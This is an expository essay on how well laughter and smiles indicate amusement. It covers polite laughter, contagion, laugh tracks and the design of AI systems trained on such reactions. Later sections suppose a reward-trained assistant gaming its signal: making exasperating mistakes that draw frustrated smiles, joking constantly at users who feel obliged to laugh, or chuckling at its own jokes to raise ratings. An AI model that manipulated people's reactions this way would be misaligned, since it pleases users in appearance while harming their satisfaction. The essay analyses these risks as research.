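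Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that smiling may track amusement so well because amusement is social. They point out that most humour is about people or comes from people, so someone alone with a joke may still be responding to other people, in a sense. If they are right, laughter would carry information about funniness partly because it is social, and premise 1 would count against premise 2.

### Silent amusement

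Using a camera to detect amusement can produce false negatives as well as false positives. In one experiment that Reisenzein and colleagues describe, an average of 57% of people smiled at a single joke. Some of the other 43% presumably thought the joke was bad, but others may have enjoyed it without smiling. More people smile at stronger or livelier comedy. An unexpected funny event made 90% of people smile or laugh, and an experimenter who clowned around made everyone show a Duchenne smile.

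Accepting only Duchenne smiles would avoid some false alarms but cause many more misses, since only 23% of people gave one in response to a joke. Some false alarms would also remain. In the same experiment, tickling made 61% of people smile, slightly more than the jokes did, and 15% gave a Duchenne smile.

People also hide their amusement. The brain regulates how much of a feeling reaches the face, according to a review of 49 neuroscience papers discussed in *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026). In Mitschke and colleagues' experiments, face-reading software would have wrongly scored the jokes lower when people hid their reactions. A commuter listening to a comedy podcast in a quiet train carriage would show similarly little amusement.

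When people tried to keep a straight face, the small smiles that escaped were more closely related to their ratings of the jokes than their smiles were when they could react freely. They also found it harder to hide their reactions to the funnier jokes. A slight smile in a library may therefore be better evidence of amusement than a grin at home, but the software would have to know that the user is in a library.

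Distraction, by contrast, reduced both smiling and amusement. In the second experiment, people spent one block searching a poster for hidden objects while the jokes played, and their average rating fell from 2.01 to 1.60, the lowest in the study. Their smiles accurately reflected how funny they found the jokes at that moment, but anyone who used either smiles or written ratings to judge how good the jokes were would have underrated them.

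Mitschke and colleagues also noticed that very funny jokes seemed to activate the brow muscle as well as the smiling muscles, as intense smiles sometimes do. Their smile index subtracts brow activity, so it may understate the strongest reactions. Software that treats a furrowed brow as a sign of displeasure could likewise underrate the jokes people like best.

It is harder to know how far these results apply to other people. In the two experiments, 63 of the 80 listeners were women, and all were native German speakers aged 19 to 36. In an older study of pleasant and unpleasant pictures, the correlation between smiling and enjoyment was 0.36 for women and 0.04 for men. That study wasn't about humour, but it shows that a signal that works for a system's female users can be almost worthless for its male users.

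Cultures may also differ, since social rules help determine when people show what they feel. Reisenzein and colleagues don't report a comparison between cultures for the within-person correlation with amusement. Comparing each user with their own average would still work in a country where people smile less at everything but smile most at what they find funniest. But no adjustment will recover what people thought of a joke in situations where custom keeps them from smiling at all.

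### What a single laugh reveals

A correlation of 0.71 is hard to picture, but it can be turned into a more practical number. Take two jokes that the same person has heard in the same setting, and guess that the one with the bigger smile is the one they found funnier. If smiles and ratings follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, the chance of guessing correctly is:

P(correct) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

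With no correlation, the chance of guessing correctly is 50%. It rises to 75% at Ruch's correlation of 0.71, and to 69% at 0.56, the lowest of the within-person results. The between-person correlations compare two viewers of a film. Guessing that the one who smiled more was also more amused would be correct between 60% and 69% of the time.

So one person's smile is useful but fallible evidence of which joke is funnier, and several people's smiles are much better evidence. Suppose 11 people agree about which of two jokes is funnier, and each person's smiles correctly indicate that joke 75% of the time. If they listen separately and their errors are unrelated, the majority will indicate the right joke about 97% of the time. Premise 2 is therefore wrong about people who hear the jokes in similar conditions. Laughter was less closely tied to funniness than smiling was in the clown study, and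 most of the other research measured smiles, so the figures for laughter alone may be somewhat lower.

Premise 2 is much closer to the truth when the settings differ. Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that company, especially that of friends, lowers the threshold for showing amusement. If people smile at anything above 7 on a 0-to-10 scale of amusement when alone, but at anything above 3 among friends, a joke that amuses them at level 5 will get smiles at a party, while a better joke, at level 6, will get none from people listening alone. Anyone who compared the jokes by counting smiles would choose the worse one, and a larger sample would make them more confident in that choice.

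## Politeness: laughter given to please someone

People may need less amusement to laugh when they are among friends, but they may laugh politely without being amused at all. A new employee, for example, might laugh at a manager's pun to avoid an awkward silence. If many laughs are like this, a system that counts them will give credit to jokes that nobody enjoyed. The obvious remedy is to detect and discard polite laughs, but this works only if software can distinguish them from other laughs.

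Researchers usually start by distinguishing laughs by how much control people have over them. Spontaneous laughter is unintended and hard to suppress, whereas people have some control over volitional laughter. According to Kamiloğlu, Tanaka and colleagues (2022) in *Perception of group membership from spontaneous and volitional laughter*, an evolutionarily old system near the brain's midline controls spontaneous laughter, while volitional laughter depends on the regions of motor cortex that control learned sounds such as speech. Cai, White and colleagues (2024) note in *Autistic adults perceive and experience laughter differently to non-autistic adults* that there is no clear cut-off between the two types, especially in how closely each is associated with positive feeling.

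Polite laughter is volitional laughter that people give for someone else's sake, whether or not they are amused. A guest who enjoys the host's story may still laugh longer than they otherwise would, to please the host. Nervous laughter releases tension and can break out in people who would rather keep quiet, so it is not always volitional or polite.

Spontaneous laughter doesn't guarantee amusement either. Szameitat, Szameitat and Wildgruber (2022), in *Vocal Expression of Affective States in Spontaneous Laughter*, recorded groups of friends who watched videos and tickled each other, without telling them that the study was about laughter. Besides joy, the friends reported feeling embarrassment, pity or schadenfreude (pleasure in someone else's misfortune) at some of the videos they laughed at. Software that detected spontaneous laughter perfectly would still count laughter from tickling.

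### What laughs do in conversation

*We went to look for meaning* (2021) reports about one laugh every 14 utterances in the spoken part of the British National Corpus, a large collection of everyday English. In *Multi-layered analysis of laughter* (2016), Mazzocconi, Tian and Ginzburg distinguish what a laugh sounds like, what it is about, what it means and what it does. In their account, a laugh literally means that something has just made the laugher feel better, by a little or a lot, so even a sad person can laugh sincerely. People can also convey this meaning without much sincerity, and what the laugh achieves depends on the context.

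Mazzocconi and colleagues applied the scheme to 657 laughs in 160 minutes of conversation by two French pairs and two Chinese pairs. Each pair planned a shared apartment, invented an embarrassing film scene and acted out an interview at a border. The table lists the most common functions in descending order of frequency.

| Function | Example from the recordings |
|---|---|
| Showing enjoyment | A listener hears about a man who put a steak on the edge of a balcony, and laughs while saying "you have weird buddies!" |
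| Smoothing | A border officer laughs before telling a parent-in-law that the usual questions still apply |
| Showing agreement | Someone laughs and says "yes! why not?" to a plan to cook pasta |
| Marking funniness | A speaker laughs while describing how a friend got splashed with iced tea |
| Inducing benevolence | Someone laughs while trying out an awkward line for the film, to win the partner's agreement |

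Smoothing and inducing benevolence are closest to what most people mean by polite laughter, but smoothing can also accompany bad news. *Making Light of Troubles* describes laughter in conversation as a message that a problem shouldn't be taken seriously. A user who tells a voice assistant "no, that's not what I asked" may laugh to soften the complaint. Software that treats the laugh as a reward would then reinforce the mistake.

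Showing enjoyment was the most common function of laughter in these conversations. The researchers also judged that about 85% of the laughs conveyed that something was incongruous, or clashed with what people would expect, which is common in humour. These results don't suggest that most laughter is insincere. But the tasks were playful, the sample of four pairs was very small, and the researchers had to judge each laugh's purpose as observers. A second coder, who checked a tenth of the material, agreed with them on 87% of the French codes and 91% of the Chinese ones.

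Mazzocconi and colleagues also found that people sometimes laugh at something said several remarks earlier, or at something they are about to say. The remark just before a laugh may therefore not be what the person is laughing at, which is another reason to doubt Provine's finding that most laughs follow unfunny remarks.

### Laughing at the boss's jokes

People laugh more when they depend on someone else. *What's so funny about not having money?* (Stillman, Baumeister and DeWall, 2007) reports two studies of this effect. In the first, an interviewer told jokes to participants, who laughed more if the interviewer decided how much money they would get than if no money was at stake. In the second, participants who expected another person to decide their reward laughed more than participants with high power, even when they were alone. They also laughed more at a coworker who had as little power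 as they did.

The second study makes simple flattery a less likely explanation, because someone alone has nobody to flatter and the coworker had no money to hand out. Stillman and colleagues suggest that having little power makes people keen to find friends, and so readier to laugh in general. If so, some of the extra laughter may have been spontaneous, and a filter that removes polite laughs would keep it.

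People admit to faking amusement at work. In *Faking it with the boss's jokes?*, Hu, Parke and colleagues (2024) tested whether leaders who joke more put pressure on their staff to fake or exaggerate positive emotions, which psychologists call surface acting, however good the jokes are. In a field experiment, they randomly assigned 100 managers on a part-time degree course in southern China either to use more humour for a week or to a control group, then surveyed one subordinate of each. According to SuchScience's summary, *When Bosses Joke Too Much*, the average surface acting score was 2.15 when managers joked more and 1.72 in the control group.

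In the second experiment, about 200 people in an American laboratory joined small discussion groups led by a professional actor. The actor's script had either many jokes or few. In some groups he dressed formally and stressed his authority, while in others he dressed casually and treated everyone as an equal. SuchScience gives average surface acting scores of 3.12 with many jokes and 2.28 with few, and the effect was stronger when the actor stressed his authority. The researchers then surveyed employees of a Chinese technology firm over four weeks. In all three studies, more humour from leaders went with more surface acting, which went with more emotional exhaustion and lower job satisfaction.

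Randall S Peterson's *A little humour goes a long way* (2024), an article about the research that features one of the researchers, adds that people in the laboratory faked their reactions even when they found the leader funny. A faked laugh may therefore be an exaggerated small laugh, and doesn't show that the joke failed. The scores also come from surveys about faking rather than counts of laughs, so they can't show what share of laughs at work are fake.

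The number of jokes mattered regardless of their quality, which is worrying for a designer. A system rewarded for each laugh could get more reward by joking constantly with people who feel obliged to respond. The laugh count would rise while users grew more tired and less satisfied. This fits premise 4, though it depends on users feeling that obligation.

Polite laughter can make good jokes harder to distinguish from bad ones, even when the good ones still get more laughs. Suppose someone laughs spontaneously at 30% of good jokes and 10% of bad ones, and laughs politely at half of the jokes that would otherwise leave them silent. They will laugh at 65% of the good jokes and 55% of the bad ones. A laugh is now only 1.2 times as likely after a good joke as after a bad one, instead of three times. A designer would need about six times as many reactions to detect the difference as reliably.

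Polite laughter can change how jokes rank if some jokes get more of it than others. People know they are expected to laugh after a riddle with an obvious punchline, but they may feel no obligation to react to a dry remark. A system trained on laughs might therefore learn to choose riddles even if its users prefer dry remarks.

### Filtering out polite laughs

Spontaneous laughs tend to sound different from voluntary ones. *Should we laugh?* (Krepsz, Horváth and colleagues, 2023) compared laughs from Hungarian conversations that most listeners heard as involuntary with laughs that most heard as voluntary. The involuntary-sounding laughs were longer (more than 900 milliseconds on average, against 520), higher pitched (352 Hz against 288) and quieter. Their pitch also varied more, over about an octave compared with a third of an octave. *The Perception of Spontaneous and Volitional Laughter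 Across 21 Societies* (Bryant, Fessler and colleagues, 2018) reports that spontaneous laughs also tend to contain more breathy sound without a clear pitch.

People and software can use these differences, with moderate success. Guessing would be right half the time in each row of the table.

| Study | Source of the volitional laughs | Who or what judged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant and colleagues | Women told "now laugh" | 884 listeners in 21 societies | 64% |
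| Bryant and colleagues | The same recordings | Statistical model using sound | 77% |
| Kamiloğlu and colleagues | People told to laugh politely at unfunny jokes | 404 Dutch and Japanese listeners | 76% of spontaneous laughs, 73% of volitional ones |
| Krepsz and colleagues | Conversational laughs that listeners heard as voluntary | Software trained on labelled laughs | 66% |
| Krepsz and colleagues | The same recordings | Software that also used 159 unlabelled laughs | 73% |

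Bryant and colleagues' listeners did better than chance at telling spontaneous laughs from laughs made on command in every society, with averages from 56% to 69%, even though all the laughs came from American women. But a laugh made on command isn't meant to please anyone, and it may sound odder than a real polite laugh. The spontaneous laughs came from conversations between friends, and some may also have been partly deliberate.

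Kamiloğlu and colleagues came closer to polite laughter by having someone tell bad jokes. They recorded spontaneous laughter from people watching videos they had chosen as funny. To keep the experiment short for museum visitors, the researchers used a pilot test to narrow 795 laughs to 16 that sounded authentic and that listeners could most easily tell apart. Listeners would probably be less accurate on ordinary laughs because of this selection. People who laugh politely in real life also have a reason to be convincing. Peterson points out that an employee who fakes a laugh has to make it sound real enough not to offend the boss.

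Krepsz and colleagues took 49 laughs by women from natural three-person conversations, rather than using posed laughter. They asked 170 people whether each laugh sounded voluntary or involuntary. At least two-thirds of the listeners agreed on only 45% of the laughs, and at least 80% agreed on just one laugh in ten. Some of the disputed laughs may have been partly voluntary, while others may have been impossible to judge without the conversation around them.

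The software in that study sorted only the laughs that listeners had agreed on. There were about 22 of these, with about seven in each test, so one mistake changed the score by 14 percentage points. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 100% over 200 random splits of the data. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the software matched listeners' judgments, since nobody knew which laughs were really voluntary. An earlier classifier by Tanaka and Campbell, which Krepsz and colleagues review, had the same limitation. It separated polite from mirthful laughs with better than 70% accuracy, but the labels came from a majority vote of 20 observers.

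Bryant and colleagues' model correctly identified about 80% of spontaneous laughs and 74% of volitional ones. A filter with these error rates helps less when spontaneous laughs are rare. Suppose only 20 of a user's 100 laughs are spontaneous. The filter would keep 16 of those and about 21 of the 80 volitional laughs. The share of spontaneous laughs would rise from 20% to about 43%, but most of the laughs kept would still be volitional.

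The filter also depends on who labels the training data. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults rated how authentic laughs sounded. Both groups rated genuine laughs about 5.6 on average, but autistic adults rated posed laughs 3.9 and non-autistic adults rated them 3.3. According to *Laughter and culture*, listeners from small-scale societies in Bryant and colleagues' study were slightly more inclined to call any laugh fake. A filter trained on one group's labels may therefore be too strict or too lenient by another group's standards.

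Status may also affect how a laugh sounds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Laughter Conveys Social Status* describes a study of an American fraternity in which established members gave more dominant laughs than new recruits. Dominant laughs were higher pitched and more variable in tone, as spontaneous laughs tend to be. A filter that relied on pitch could therefore count a confident laugh as amusement and discard a junior person's quieter, amused laugh.

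Even perfect detection of polite laughter would not separate amused people from unamused ones. Mazzocconi and colleagues object to sorting laughs into "mirthful" and "polite" because someone can laugh politely while feeling mirthful. A filter that removed every polite laugh would therefore discard laughs from some people who were amused. Asking people how funny the joke was would identify some of them, though politeness can affect their answers too.

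### Smiles of frustration

People also smile when they are frustrated. In *Acted vs. Natural Frustration and Delight* (2011), the computer scientists Ehsan Hoque and Rosalind Picard asked people to act out frustration, and in 90% of cases they did not smile. When the researchers then gave people a frustrating task on a computer, people smiled in 90% of cases, even though they reported being significantly frustrated.

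A frustrated smile is a more serious problem than a polite laugh at a weak joke, because it follows something the person disliked. Comparing a user's face before and after the assistant's answer would not help if the answer caused both the frustration and the smile. A system rewarded for every smile could learn to make exasperating mistakes. Hoque and Picard also found that computers recognised acted expressions much more easily than natural ones, so a smile detector tested on actors may look far more reliable than it will be with real users.

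### Politeness towards machines

There is some evidence that people are polite to computers, so a joke-telling system may receive polite laughter. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney found that people rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when they gave it on paper or on a different computer. The study measured ratings rather than laughter, but its result suggests that an assistant shouldn't ask users to rate its own jokes.

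*On Laughter and Speech-Laugh, Based on Observations of Child-Robot Interaction* (2019) reports that laughter made up only 0.4% of a large database of children's conversations with a robot, but that it appeared to have the same functions as laughter between adults. The paper describes telling types of laughter apart automatically as especially difficult, and considers it more promising to estimate how much someone tends to laugh over a whole interaction. Such an estimate might show that a child was having a good time, but not which of the robot's remarks was funny.

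This is weak evidence for polite laughter at machines, because neither study tested whether an adult alone with a voice assistant laughs at its jokes to be nice. Adults may feel little need to, because an assistant can't be offended or cut their pay. They might still laugh to please a friend who has asked the assistant for a joke.

The pressure would be greater if the machine had some power over the user. An applicant interviewed by an AI system that scores candidates is in much the same position as the participants in Stillman and colleagues' study, whose interviewer controlled their money. If the system makes a joke, the applicant has a good reason to laugh even if it isn't funny.

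## Contagion: laugh tracks and the laughter of others

People also laugh because someone near them is laughing, often without trying to please anyone. Psychologists call this contagion. Television producers have relied on it for decades by adding laugh tracks, recorded laughter that plays after the jokes. Deseret News reports Provine's explanation that laugh tracks work because people who hear laughter tend to start laughing themselves.

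Hearing others laugh might make a listener laugh more without feeling any different, or it might make them more amused. Listeners might also say they are more amused when they aren't, because everyone else seems to like the joke and they don't want to seem to have missed it. A microphone can pick up only the extra laughter. Ratings go up whether people feel more amused or only say so, so it is hard to tell from them which has happened.

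### Laughing at a box

In a 1992 study, Provine tested whether laughter can be contagious without a joke. He took a laugh box, a toy that plays recorded laughter, into undergraduate classes and set it off ten times, with a pause after each burst. Nearly half of the students said they laughed at the first burst, and more than 90% said they smiled. The effect soon wore off, and by the tenth burst about three-quarters of the students called the sound obnoxious.

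Provine (1996), in *Contagious Yawning and Laughter*, attributes contagion to a feature detector, a mechanism in the brain that responds specifically to the sound of a laugh. He regarded the response as automatic. The laugh-box trials fit this idea but don't establish it, because the students could also hear one another and may have found the situation funny. Johnson, for example, thought the sight of the burly, bearded Provine holding up a laughing Elmo doll was funny in itself. The trials also can't show whether laughter makes jokes seem funnier, because they didn't include any jokes.

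### Forty dad jokes

*Modulation of humor ratings of bad jokes by other people's laughter* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 40 puns recorded by a professional comedian, including "What state has the smallest drinks? Mini-soda!" Twenty students heard the puns without added laughter and rated them from 1 (not funny) to 7 (hilarious). The average for each pun fell between 1.5 and 3.75, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

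The researchers also recorded six adults laughing, both on command and at something they found funny, according to News Sniffer's *With Dad Jokes, a Little Laugh Track Goes a Long Way*. They added these posed and spontaneous laughs to the ends of the jokes and played the results to 72 other adults, 24 of them autistic. In an interview, the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Bring in the Laughs* (2019), Qing Cai, who led the study, says the researchers used weak jokes because they left room for ratings to rise and because earlier research suggested that autistic people understand puns about as well as other people do.

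The jokes got higher ratings with posed laughter than the students had given them without laughter, and higher ratings still with spontaneous laughter. News reports give different figures for the increase. Smithsonian Magazine reports 10% for posed laughter and 15 to 20% for spontaneous laughter, while The Loh Down on Science's *Chuckle Tracks* reports 5% and 13%. Some of the difference may come from how the percentages were calculated. A rise from 2.5 to 3 is a 20% increase in the rating, but only 8% of the length of a scale from 1 to 7. News Sniffer's example, a joke about a dinosaur paying its bills with "Tyrannosaurus checks", rose from about 2 to more than 3 with spontaneous laughter, which is much more than either average and probably not typical.

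Different people rated the jokes with and without laughter, which weakens the comparison with silence. Andrews (2019) notes in *Laugh Tracks Do Actually Make Jokes Funnier* that the 20 students who rated the jokes without laughter took no further part. If those students were harder to please, the other adults would have given higher ratings even without the laughter.

Groups can differ in how generously they rate jokes. The autistic adults rated the jokes higher than the non-autistic adults did, although both groups heard them with laughter. Sophie Scott, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that she suspects the autistic adults were just more generous. Cai says in her interview that the team had no laughter-free ratings from autistic adults to check this against. If the students and everyone else differed in generosity in a similar way, that difference would look exactly like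 an effect of laughter.

The comparison between posed and spontaneous laughter is sounder because the same people heard both. It shows that the kind of laugh matters, but not that either kind is better than no laughter. Scott also overstates the evidence when she says, in Medical Xpress' *Canned laughter works, finds study of 'dad jokes'* (2019), that laughter helps "no matter how funny or unfunny the joke is". None of the jokes averaged more than 3.75 out of 7 to begin with, so the study can't show what laughter does for a good joke.

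### Funny words in a brain scanner

A later experiment by some of the same researchers casts some doubt on the comparison with silence. In *Mapping the differential impact of spontaneous and conversational laughter*, Cai, Lavan and colleagues (2024) had a comedian read out 300 funny words. Autistic and non-autistic adults heard the words in a brain scanner, followed by spontaneous laughter, controlled "conversational" laughter or unrecognisable scrambled voices. Afterwards, 48 people heard 200 of the words again with the same laughs and rated them from 1 to 7.

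Words followed by spontaneous laughter averaged 3.34, and words followed by conversational laughter averaged 3.27. With about 9,500 ratings, the 0.07 difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is tiny. The researchers left out the words with scrambled voices because pandemic rules limited their time, so these listeners rated no words without laughter.

However, to choose the words, the researchers had already asked 58 other people to rate the recordings without laughter. The chosen words averaged 3.31, which is between the two figures with laughter. On this comparison, laughter had almost no effect on the ratings. The people in the scanner had already heard each word once, and the words may have seemed less funny the second time, which could have hidden some benefit from laughter. But the dad-joke experiment also compares different groups, and it is hard to justify trusting only the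 comparison in which laughter helped.

Brain scans of non-autistic adults showed more activity during conversational laughter than during spontaneous laughter in a region at the front of the brain that helps people work out what others are thinking. Cai and colleagues suggest that these listeners were trying to understand why the person was laughing. Autistic adults showed no such difference, yet the two kinds of laugh affected both groups' ratings similarly. Laughter may therefore affect how funny people find a word whether or not they try to work out why someone is laughing.

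### A laughing face after the punchline

The third experiment by Mitschke and colleagues avoids the problem of comparing different groups. Forty-one people listened to 60 of the short question-and-answer jokes used in the first two experiments. After each punchline, they watched a three-second video of a man or woman who laughed or kept a neutral face, and then rated the joke from 1 to 5. They had to hide their reactions to half of the jokes.

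| Average rating | After a laughing face | After a neutral face |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting freely | 2.41 | 2.07 |
| Hiding reactions | 2.25 | 1.93 |

Another person's laughter raised a joke's rating by about a third of a point. Harsh raters or weak jokes can't explain the difference, because everyone saw both laughing and neutral faces, and the researchers varied which jokes went with which videos. When people were trying to keep a straight face, they still began to smile on 14% of the jokes followed by laughter, compared with 8% of those followed by a neutral face.

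The results also test Scott's guess that the cricket commentators' listeners think the joke must be good because it made them laugh. If people rated jokes higher because they noticed themselves laughing along, hiding their reactions should have weakened the laughing face's effect. It hardly changed, at 0.34 points when people reacted freely and 0.32 when they hid their reactions. The laughing face seems to have raised ratings mostly in some other way, although people holding back a laugh may still notice that they want to laugh.

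A blank stare after a punchline can make a joke seem worse, so the difference might arise because the neutral face lowered the ratings rather than because the laughing face raised them. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people who heard the jokes without any face gave average ratings of 2.27 and 2.01 in the first two experiments. The 2.07 after a neutral face is between them, and the 2.41 after a laughing face is above both.

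It is less clear whether the listeners were more amused or only reported more amusement. The people in the videos couldn't see the ratings, so the listeners had no reason to raise them to please those people. But each listener saw about 30 laughing faces and 30 neutral ones, and could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Such guessing is a less likely explanation for the smiles that people failed to hide, since they were trying not to smile. Even so, people may smile back at a laughing face without finding the joke any funnier.

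The same uncertainty applies to the dad joke study. Hess's *Scientists Discover Trick to Make You Laugh* reports that the researchers left open whether the laughter was contagious or worked by suggesting that other people approved of the joke. Contagion would more naturally produce real amusement, while perceived approval could also lead people to adjust their answers.

### When other people's laughter doesn't help

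In *It's not funny if they're laughing* (2005), Platow, Haslam and colleagues played participants a recording with or without canned laughter. They told those who heard the laughter that it came either from members of their own group or from outsiders. People who thought the laughter came from their own group laughed and smiled more, laughed for longer and rated the material higher than those who thought it came from outsiders or who heard none.

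In Platow and colleagues' study, it mattered who people thought was laughing, which suggests that the sound of a laugh alone isn't enough to make people laugh. Provine's automatic response may still exist, but the result implies that beliefs about the laughers can override it. It also makes it less likely that canned laughter works just by marking where the joke is, since outsiders' laughter marks the same place. But outsiders may have different tastes, which would make their laughter a less useful hint.

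The preference for one's own group may vary between cultures. In Kamiloğlu and colleagues' study, Dutch listeners tended to rate a laugh as more positive when they believed it came from their own group, but Japanese listeners did not, according to The Medical Republic. The listeners rated only the laughs, so the study doesn't show whether Japanese listeners would find a joke equally funny whoever was laughing at it.

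Laugh tracks increase most children's enjoyment of cartoons but make no significant difference for autistic children, according to Medical Xpress. Cai and colleagues cite research in which autistic children enjoyed cartoons less with a laugh track. A laugh track that raises the average rating could therefore make a programme less enjoyable for some viewers.

Some laugh-track experiments from the 1970s found that people laughed more but didn't rate the material any higher. The experiments on live company found the same, possibly because they were too small to detect a change in ratings. In the experiments by Mitschke and colleagues, individual ratings typically differed from the average by about 1.1 points, so a rise of 0.34 is roughly 0.3 standard deviations. If Devereux and Ginsburg divided their 162 participants evenly, each group had 54 people. A comparison between two groups of that size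 would detect a rise of 0.3 standard deviations only about a third of the time.

Mitschke and colleagues could detect the rise in ratings because each person rated 60 jokes and served as their own comparison. Company may therefore raise ratings a little, but its much larger effect on laughter would still need another explanation.

### Why a rating is not always a clean check

Researchers often use ratings to check whether a laugh means that someone found a joke funny. This check is less reliable if other people's laughter affects the ratings as well as the laughs. Suppose people listening alone rate a riddle 2.2 and a pun 2.4. If an audience hears the riddle with a laugh track and the pun without one, and the laugh track adds 0.34, the riddle will score 2.54 and appear funnier. The audience will probably also laugh more at the riddle, so the laughs and ratings will agree, and anyone who compares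 them will be more confident in the mistaken conclusion that the riddle is funnier.

A simple model shows where the false agreement comes from. Let F be how funny a listener would find a joke alone, and L how much other people laugh at it:

laughter = F + bL + chance

rating = F + aL + chance

Here b and a are how strongly other people's laughter affects the listener's laughter and rating. If F, L and the two chance terms are unrelated to each other, then:

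covariance of laughter and rating = variance of F + ab × variance of L

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The first term on the right is agreement that comes from the joke, and the second is agreement that comes from the other people. When everyone listens alone, L is always zero and the second term disappears. Mitschke and colleagues' first two experiments therefore test how well smiling tracks funniness more fairly than a survey of people leaving a comedy club would.

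Contagion also makes a crowd less informative than its size suggests. The smiles of 11 people who listen separately are much better evidence than one person's, but if they sit together and ten of them simply copy the eleventh, they are no better. For cases in between, statisticians use this formula:

effective number of listeners = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.3, 11 people in a room provide about as much information as 2.75 people listening separately, and 1,000 people in a theatre provide only as much as 3.3. Playing the joke to several small audiences would help far more than playing it to one larger audience.

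A real audience usually laughs more at better jokes, so a listener who rates a joke more highly because the audience is laughing may be judging it more accurately. How well recorded laughter reflects a joke's quality depends on the people who edited it. Scott told Medical Xpress that producers turned to canned laughter because some comedies weren't funny enough to get a long laugh from a live audience. The makers of *Friends* instead recorded a real audience and amplified its laughter for the jokes it had liked.

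Amplifying real laughter exaggerates the difference between strong and weak jokes, while adding canned laughter to the weak ones can hide it. Some humour datasets use audience laughter to label which lines are funny, so a system trained on them may partly learn where a sound editor added or amplified laughter.

A cleaner check is to have different people rate the joke without hearing anyone laugh, as the 20 students did with the dad jokes. Asking the original listeners again the next day would be less useful, because they may remember enjoying themselves and credit the joke for it. But ratings made without hearing laughter may undervalue comedy written for a crowd.

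### Whether the extra enjoyment is a mistake

Higher ratings are an error if people say they are more amused when they aren't. It is less clear that anything is wrong if they really are more amused. Someone who enjoys a film more in a full cinema has had a better evening, and few people would want to lower that person's rating.

Patridge and Jordan would ask whether the laughter gives people the right kind of reason to be amused. A stranger's laugh is not a feature of the pun about Minnesota, so it doesn't seem to make amusement at the pun more reasonable. On this view, the listener has enjoyed the joke more even though it is no funnier.

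But a laugh can also help someone notice what is funny. A listener who took "Mini-soda" for a made-up word might hear laughter, think again and recognise the name of the state. The extra amusement would come from understanding the joke, which is what Levinson's definition of humour requires. Researchers could test this by adding laughter to jokes with an obvious point and to jokes with a hidden one. If laughter helps mainly by prompting people to think again, it should raise ratings more when the point is hidden.

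When comedy is written for an audience, it is reasonable to treat the laughter as part of the performance. A stand-up comedian pauses to leave room for the expected laugh, and the same words can sound oddly slow in an empty room.

Whether a designer should use ratings from a group depends on how people will hear the joke. If an assistant is choosing material for a party, ratings from a lively group are useful because the guests will probably laugh together too. If it is choosing a joke for someone who is alone, those ratings include enjoyment that the person won't get.

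### An assistant that laughs at its own jokes

A voice assistant could chuckle after its own punchlines. People often do this, and in the conversations Provine studied, speakers laughed more than their listeners. If users responded to the chuckle as people did to the laughing face, they would smile more and rate the assistant's jokes about a third of a point higher out of five, so training that rewarded those reactions would teach the assistant to chuckle.

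This would not necessarily stop the system from learning to tell better jokes. If a chuckle adds the same amount of reward to every joke, a good joke with a chuckle still gets more reward than a bad joke with one, so the system does best by improving its jokes and laughing at them. The incentive to improve would weaken if laughter helped bad jokes more than good ones, or if the system learned to chuckle early and training ended before its jokes got better. The experiments don't show how laughter affects good jokes, so they only partially support premise 4, that the system would learn to please people *instead of* amusing them.

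The chuckle might also work less well than a laughing face. In the experiments, the laughter came from someone other than the person telling the joke. An assistant would be laughing at its own joke, so users may discount its opinion. They may also not regard the assistant as one of their own group. The dad-joke experiment suggests that a laugh that sounds posed will help less than a spontaneous one. The designer could play a recording of someone's spontaneous laughter, but that person would have been laughing at something other than the assistant's joke.

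Laughter from a machine may still be contagious. Provine's students laughed at a box, and he described the Elmo doll to Johnson as "a glorified laugh box". The doll also shakes when it laughs, so the person holding it seems to be tickling it. An assistant that laughed at the user's jokes as well as its own could have a similar appeal.

The laugh box also suggests that a chuckle that charms someone at first may become obnoxious with daily use. Training may miss this if it gives each answer a single reward based on the user's immediate reaction, because later irritation doesn't reduce the reward for earlier chuckles. A system trained on the sum of rewards over many conversations, with the discount factor γ close to 1, could learn to laugh less often.

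A designer can measure the effect of an assistant's chuckle by adding it at random to half of the times the assistant tells each joke. Comparing users' reactions to the same joke with and without the chuckle shows how much the chuckle contributes, and repeating the comparison after a month shows whether the effect has worn off. The designer can then rank the jokes using only reactions to them without the chuckle.

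## Reward signals: systems trained on laughter, smiles and hearts

Several teams have trained systems on smiles, typed laughter or heart emojis. Their experiments test premise 4 more directly than research on laughter can, because they show how a system's behaviour changes once these reactions become its reward. Only some of the teams were trying to make a system funny. Others wanted better drawings or a chatbot that people would enjoy talking to, so their results may not carry over to jokes.

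### The designers' case

*Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) argues that an AI system should seek positive social reactions from the people around it, much as some earlier systems seek novelty. One of its examples is a home assistant that detects frustration in a user's voice and becomes less likely to repeat whatever caused it. For some tasks, such as drawing an appealing picture, designers can't write a formula for success, so they have to rely on people's responses.

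Jaques and colleagues also expected the approach to make AI safer, since a system that seeks people's satisfaction should be less likely to act against their interests. This is nearly the opposite of premise 4. The two predictions differ over whether a system can make people smile without benefiting them.

Other designers stress the drawbacks of asking people what they think. Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, point out that a robot that asked for a verdict after every joke would interrupt the conversation and seem unnatural. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, object to the usual practice of paying annotators to compare answers. Annotators follow written guidelines and may not want what ordinary users want, whereas a heart comes from the person who asked the question.

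Laughter is arguably a better measure of a joke than a rating, because comedians write jokes to make people laugh and untrained raters may be poor judges of comic writing. This argument works well for a club owner, who wants loud laughter and can measure its volume. It is weaker for a designer who wants to know how funny each listener found the joke, because people in an audience are more likely to laugh when they hear others laughing.

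### A robot that learns from laughs

*The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025), a review of comedy systems for live performance, credits the roboticist Heather Knight with pioneering, in 2010, shows in which a robot adjusts its jokes to the audience. Knight's small humanoid robot told jokes written by people and used the audience's reaction to each line to choose the next joke. The audience could also hold up red or green cards, so the robot did not depend on laughter alone. The review suggests that audiences at some of these shows may have been responding partly to the novelty of a robot doing stand-up, and not only to the jokes.

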